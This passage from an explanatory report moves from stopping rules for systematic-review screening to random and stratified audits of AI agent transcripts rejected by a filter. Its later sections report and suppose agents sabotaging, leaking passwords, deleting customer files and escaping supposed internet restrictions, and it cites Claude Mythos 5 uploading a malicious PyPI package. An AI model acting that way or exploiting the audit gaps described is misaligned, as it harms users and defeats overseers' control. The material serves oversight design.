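θ + s × (1 − θ) ÷ i

or every estimate so far is at most

θ − s × θ ÷ i

The constant s sets the width of the margin, and Fletcher and Stevenson use 0.25. With a threshold of 75%, reviewers can stop after one study if its estimate of the test's sensitivity is above about 81% or below about 56%. After five studies, the limits are about 76% and 71%. If some estimates fall above the threshold and others below it, reviewers can never stop under this rule.

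Under the second rule, the confidence boundary, reviewers stop when the estimate's 95% confidence interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold. If the estimate is 80% and the threshold is 75%, they would stop with a margin of error of 4 points but not 8. Because they check the interval after every study, the chance of a wrong decision can exceed 5%, for the same reason that repeated recall estimates mislead.

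Fletcher and Stevenson tried the rules on 135 questions from Cochrane reviews of diagnostic tests, each with at least five usable studies. The table gives results for the 75% sensitivity threshold, with two older rules for comparison.

| Rule | Same decision as with all the evidence | Records left unread | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic shrinkage | 81% | 93% | 18% |
| Confidence boundary | 93% | 74% | 42% |
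| Knee method | 98% | 75% | 91% |
| Five hidden relevant items | 99.7% | 33% | 99.9% |

On this measure the knee method saved as much reading as the confidence boundary and led to fewer wrong decisions. The confidence boundary did better on a second question, whether a test's false positive rate was below 10%. It left 85% of the records unread and agreed with the full evidence 97% of the time, compared with 75% and 99% for the knee method.

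The confidence boundary's averages combine two very different situations. For 22% of the sensitivity questions, the stopping rule was never met, so reviewers would have read everything. For the rest, they would have skipped about 95% of the records and found about a quarter of the relevant studies. Having to read everything doesn't necessarily mean the rule failed, because sometimes all the available studies together can't settle the question, and reviewers using a recall target wouldn't learn this.

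### Weighing the cost of reading against the cost of a mistake

The same two researchers bring in costs in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*. One of their cases concerns an inventor's adviser who searches for prior art, meaning earlier inventions that would make a new patent invalid. The adviser should read the next document only if

chance that it is relevant × value of perfect information > cost of reading it

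The value of perfect information is how much better the decision would turn out, on average, if the adviser knew the truth beforehand. Let b be the probability that prior art exists. Let L₁ be the loss from filing when it does exist, and L₂ the loss from not filing when it doesn't, each compared with the right decision. Then

value of perfect information = the smaller of b × L₁ and (1 − b) × L₂

Suppose that either mistake costs £20,000, that reading a document costs £40, and that b starts at 50%. Perfect information is then worth £10,000, so the next document is worth reading if it has more than a 0.4% chance of being relevant. The adviser reads several promising documents and finds no prior art. If these documents had an 80% chance of revealing any prior art that exists, b falls to 17%. Perfect information is now worth about £3,300, so the next document must have more than a 1.2% chance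 of being relevant to be worth reading. If the adviser does find prior art, the question is settled and there is no reason to read on.

Fletcher and Stevenson tested the approach on 1,000 patents, half of them with prior art in the collection, using the same ratio of costs as in this example. When both mistakes were equally costly, their best version required reading 3.3 documents on average and led to the right decision 92% of the time. The rule with hidden relevant items was right every time but required reading 2,148 documents. At £40 each, those documents would cost about £86,000 to read, over four times the cost of a wrong decision.

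In a systematic review, a single study rarely settles the question, so one version of the rule compares the value of a whole batch of records with the effort of reading them. The table shows results for 68 questions about diagnostic tests. A right decision counts as +0.25, a wrong one as −0.25, and each record read as −0.0001.

| Rule | Records read | Right decisions | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
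| Decision-theoretic, in batches | 621 | 88% | 0.129 |
| Fixed budget | 100 | 75% | 0.115 |
| Knee method | 1,586 | 98.5% | 0.084 |
| Machine-learned rule that aims for recall | 6,012 | 100% | −0.351 |

When decision-makers were willing to adopt a test on weak evidence, simply reading 100 records had a higher net value than the batch rule.

The ranking also depends heavily on how much harm a wrong decision is assumed to do. Here the harm is set equal to the work of reading 5,000 records, which takes about two weeks at a minute per record. A poor test given to thousands of patients could do far more damage. The table's figures imply that reading 6,012 records instead of 621 would be worthwhile once the harm equaled the work of reading about 46,000 records. Users who entered a figure that high would also read further under the batch rule, so the rule's usefulness is limited by how well they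 estimate the harm.

### When the missed studies are different

Both proposals assume that the studies found so far represent the ones nobody has read. Suppose there are 40 equally weighted studies of a test. The test detects 85% of cases in the 30 studies of adults and 40% in the ten studies of children. The overall figure is just under 74%, so the test fails a 75% threshold. If the ranking puts the studies of adults first, the whole confidence interval will probably be above 75% long before reviewers reach a study of children. Finding more studies of adults would only make reviewers more confident that the test passes.

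Norman and colleagues argue that missing many studies does little harm as long as the ones found are close to a random sample. In their simulations, stopping after finding a given number of relevant studies produced similar errors whether reviewers read in ranked or random order, so their ranking method seems to have introduced little bias.

Other tools do miss some kinds of study more than others. When nobody checked its rejections, Abstrackr wrongly rejected 21% of relevant observational studies but only 9% of relevant trials. It also wrongly rejected 20% of the more trustworthy studies, those with a low risk of bias, compared with 12% of the rest. *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery* found that language models became more likely to exclude studies as the inclusion criteria grew more complex. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes an AI system that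 carries out whole meta-analyses. The system missed two of the seven studies in a human-made meta-analysis, including one whose PDF it couldn't readily retrieve. Studies that are hard to download may differ from those that are free online.

Callaghan and colleagues explain that guidelines call for high recall, meaning that reviewers should miss as few studies as possible, to limit publication bias and maximize the statistical power of meta-analyses. Publication bias arises when studies with striking results are easier to find. Reviewers who let software exclude records seldom discuss the risk of missing studies. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* counted 96 published reviews that excluded records this way, and only seven addressed possible biases or limitations.

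Even the "full evidence" in these experiments is incomplete. *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* estimates that published meta-analyses missed, on average, at least 10% of the studies they should have included. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, an AI system redid 12 Cochrane reviews and found 114 eligible studies; the original reviewers had found 64. After people verified the system's work, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost one. The system also updated the reviews, so some of the extra studies may have been newer than the original searches.

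### From missed transcripts to damage

How much a missed transcript matters also depends on what the overseer has to do. An overseer deciding whether to shut down an agent may need only one clear case of sabotage, just as the patent adviser needs only one piece of prior art. An overseer replacing the passwords an agent leaked needs to find every leak, because each miss leaves a system exposed.

If there is a ceiling on how much harm one missed item can do, a limit on misses becomes a limit on harm:

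total missed harm ≤ maximum number of misses × maximum harm per item

In the made-up stream, 29,200 clean checks rule out 100 or more misses at 95% confidence. If each missed transcript can cost at most $1,000, say in wasted computing time, then 99 misses can cost at most $99,000. The actual total will usually be lower, since few misses will cost the full $1,000.

The calculation is useful when harms are small and similar. If one transcript could record a billion-dollar disaster, the same audit gives a limit of $99 billion on the harm from missed items. To get that limit below $1 billion, the auditor would have to rule out even a single miss, which means reading 95% of the rejected pool.

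An overseer can do better by grouping transcripts by the damage an agent could have done and checking the most dangerous group most heavily. The table divides 5,000 checks among three groups and assumes no check finds a miss. The two sampled groups each get half of the 5% error rate.

| What the agent could reach | Rejected transcripts | Maximum harm per miss | Checks | Misses, at most | Harm, at most |
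|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a test environment | 980,000 | $100 | 2,000 | about 1,800 | $180,000 |
| Systems that customers use | 9,000 | $50,000 | 2,000 | 14 | $700,000 |
| The company's most sensitive systems | 1,000 | No known limit | 1,000 | 0 | $0 |

After this uneven audit, up to about 1,800 misses could remain, but their total harm would be at most about $880,000. If the auditor spread the 5,000 checks evenly, at most about 590 misses could remain. However, only about five of the third group's 1,000 transcripts would be checked, so all of those misses could be in that group, where there is no limit on harm.

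Overseers must not group transcripts by the filter's own severity ratings, because a filter that misses an attack will probably also rate it as harmless. An agent's access permissions are a better basis, but they can be wrong too. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, the models were supposed to have no internet access, so an overseer would probably have put those transcripts in the first group, with a ceiling of $100. Overseers should base the ceiling on the harm an agent could do if its restrictions failed, unless tests have shown that the restrictions work.

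Before they see the results, people should also decide how much loss they can accept. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) recommends this for systematic reviews and says stakeholders should set the maximum share of lost evidence based on the consequences of missing it.

### Harm that repeats and harm that happens once

Even a light random audit will eventually catch a behaviour that keeps recurring. If people check a share a of rejected transcripts at random, the chance that they see at least one of k occurrences is

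1 − (1 − a)^k

If checkers review 1% of rejected transcripts, the chance that they have caught the behaviour at least once reaches 50% after 69 occurrences and 95% after 299. These figures assume that the filter rejects every occurrence and that checkers recognise the behaviour when they see it.

| Share checked | Chance of catching a single act | Occurrences for a 50% chance | Occurrences for a 95% chance |
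|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 10% | 10% | 7 | 29 |

If checkers recognise only half of the cases they read, a behaviour must occur 598 times for a 1% audit to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If they don't recognise the behaviour at all, it can continue indefinitely.

A random audit therefore limits the harm from a recurring behaviour. If people audit a random 1% of transcripts, the first occurrence they check will be the 100th, on average. If each occurrence costs $200, the loss by then averages $20,000 and has a 95% chance of being no more than about $60,000. Once checkers have seen one case, they can search the stored transcripts for others and change the filter to catch new ones.

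This calculation leaves out the delay between an occurrence and the moment someone reads the transcript. Suppose a fault makes agents delete customer files 1,000 times a day, and people read a 1% sample of transcripts a week later. On average, the first deletion to appear in the sample is about the hundredth, which happens within a few hours. But the agents delete files another 7,000 times before anyone reads that transcript. Sampling 10% of transcripts instead of 1% would prevent about 90 deletions on average, while reading the sample after one day instead of seven would prevent 6,000. For a fault that occurs only once a week, sampling more transcripts helps more than reading them sooner, because the fault takes about two years to occur 100 times and an extra week of delay adds only one more occurrence.

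If an agent commits a single irreversible act, a 1% audit has a 1% chance of including the transcript. By the time someone reads it, the agent may already have published confidential data or destroyed the only copy of a file. If the agent left evidence of its preparations in 50 earlier transcripts, the audit has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, but this helps only if someone reads it before the act and understands what it means.

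For one-off harms, overseers have to prevent the act or review it beforehand. They can withhold access, keep backups that the agent can't delete, or require a person's approval for certain actions. Fixed rules about which actions need approval are safer than leaving the choice to a filter, which could miss a dangerous action. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI reached 15 systems in under an hour. If software outside the agent had required approval for every upload to a public registry, a person would have seen the package before anyone could install it.
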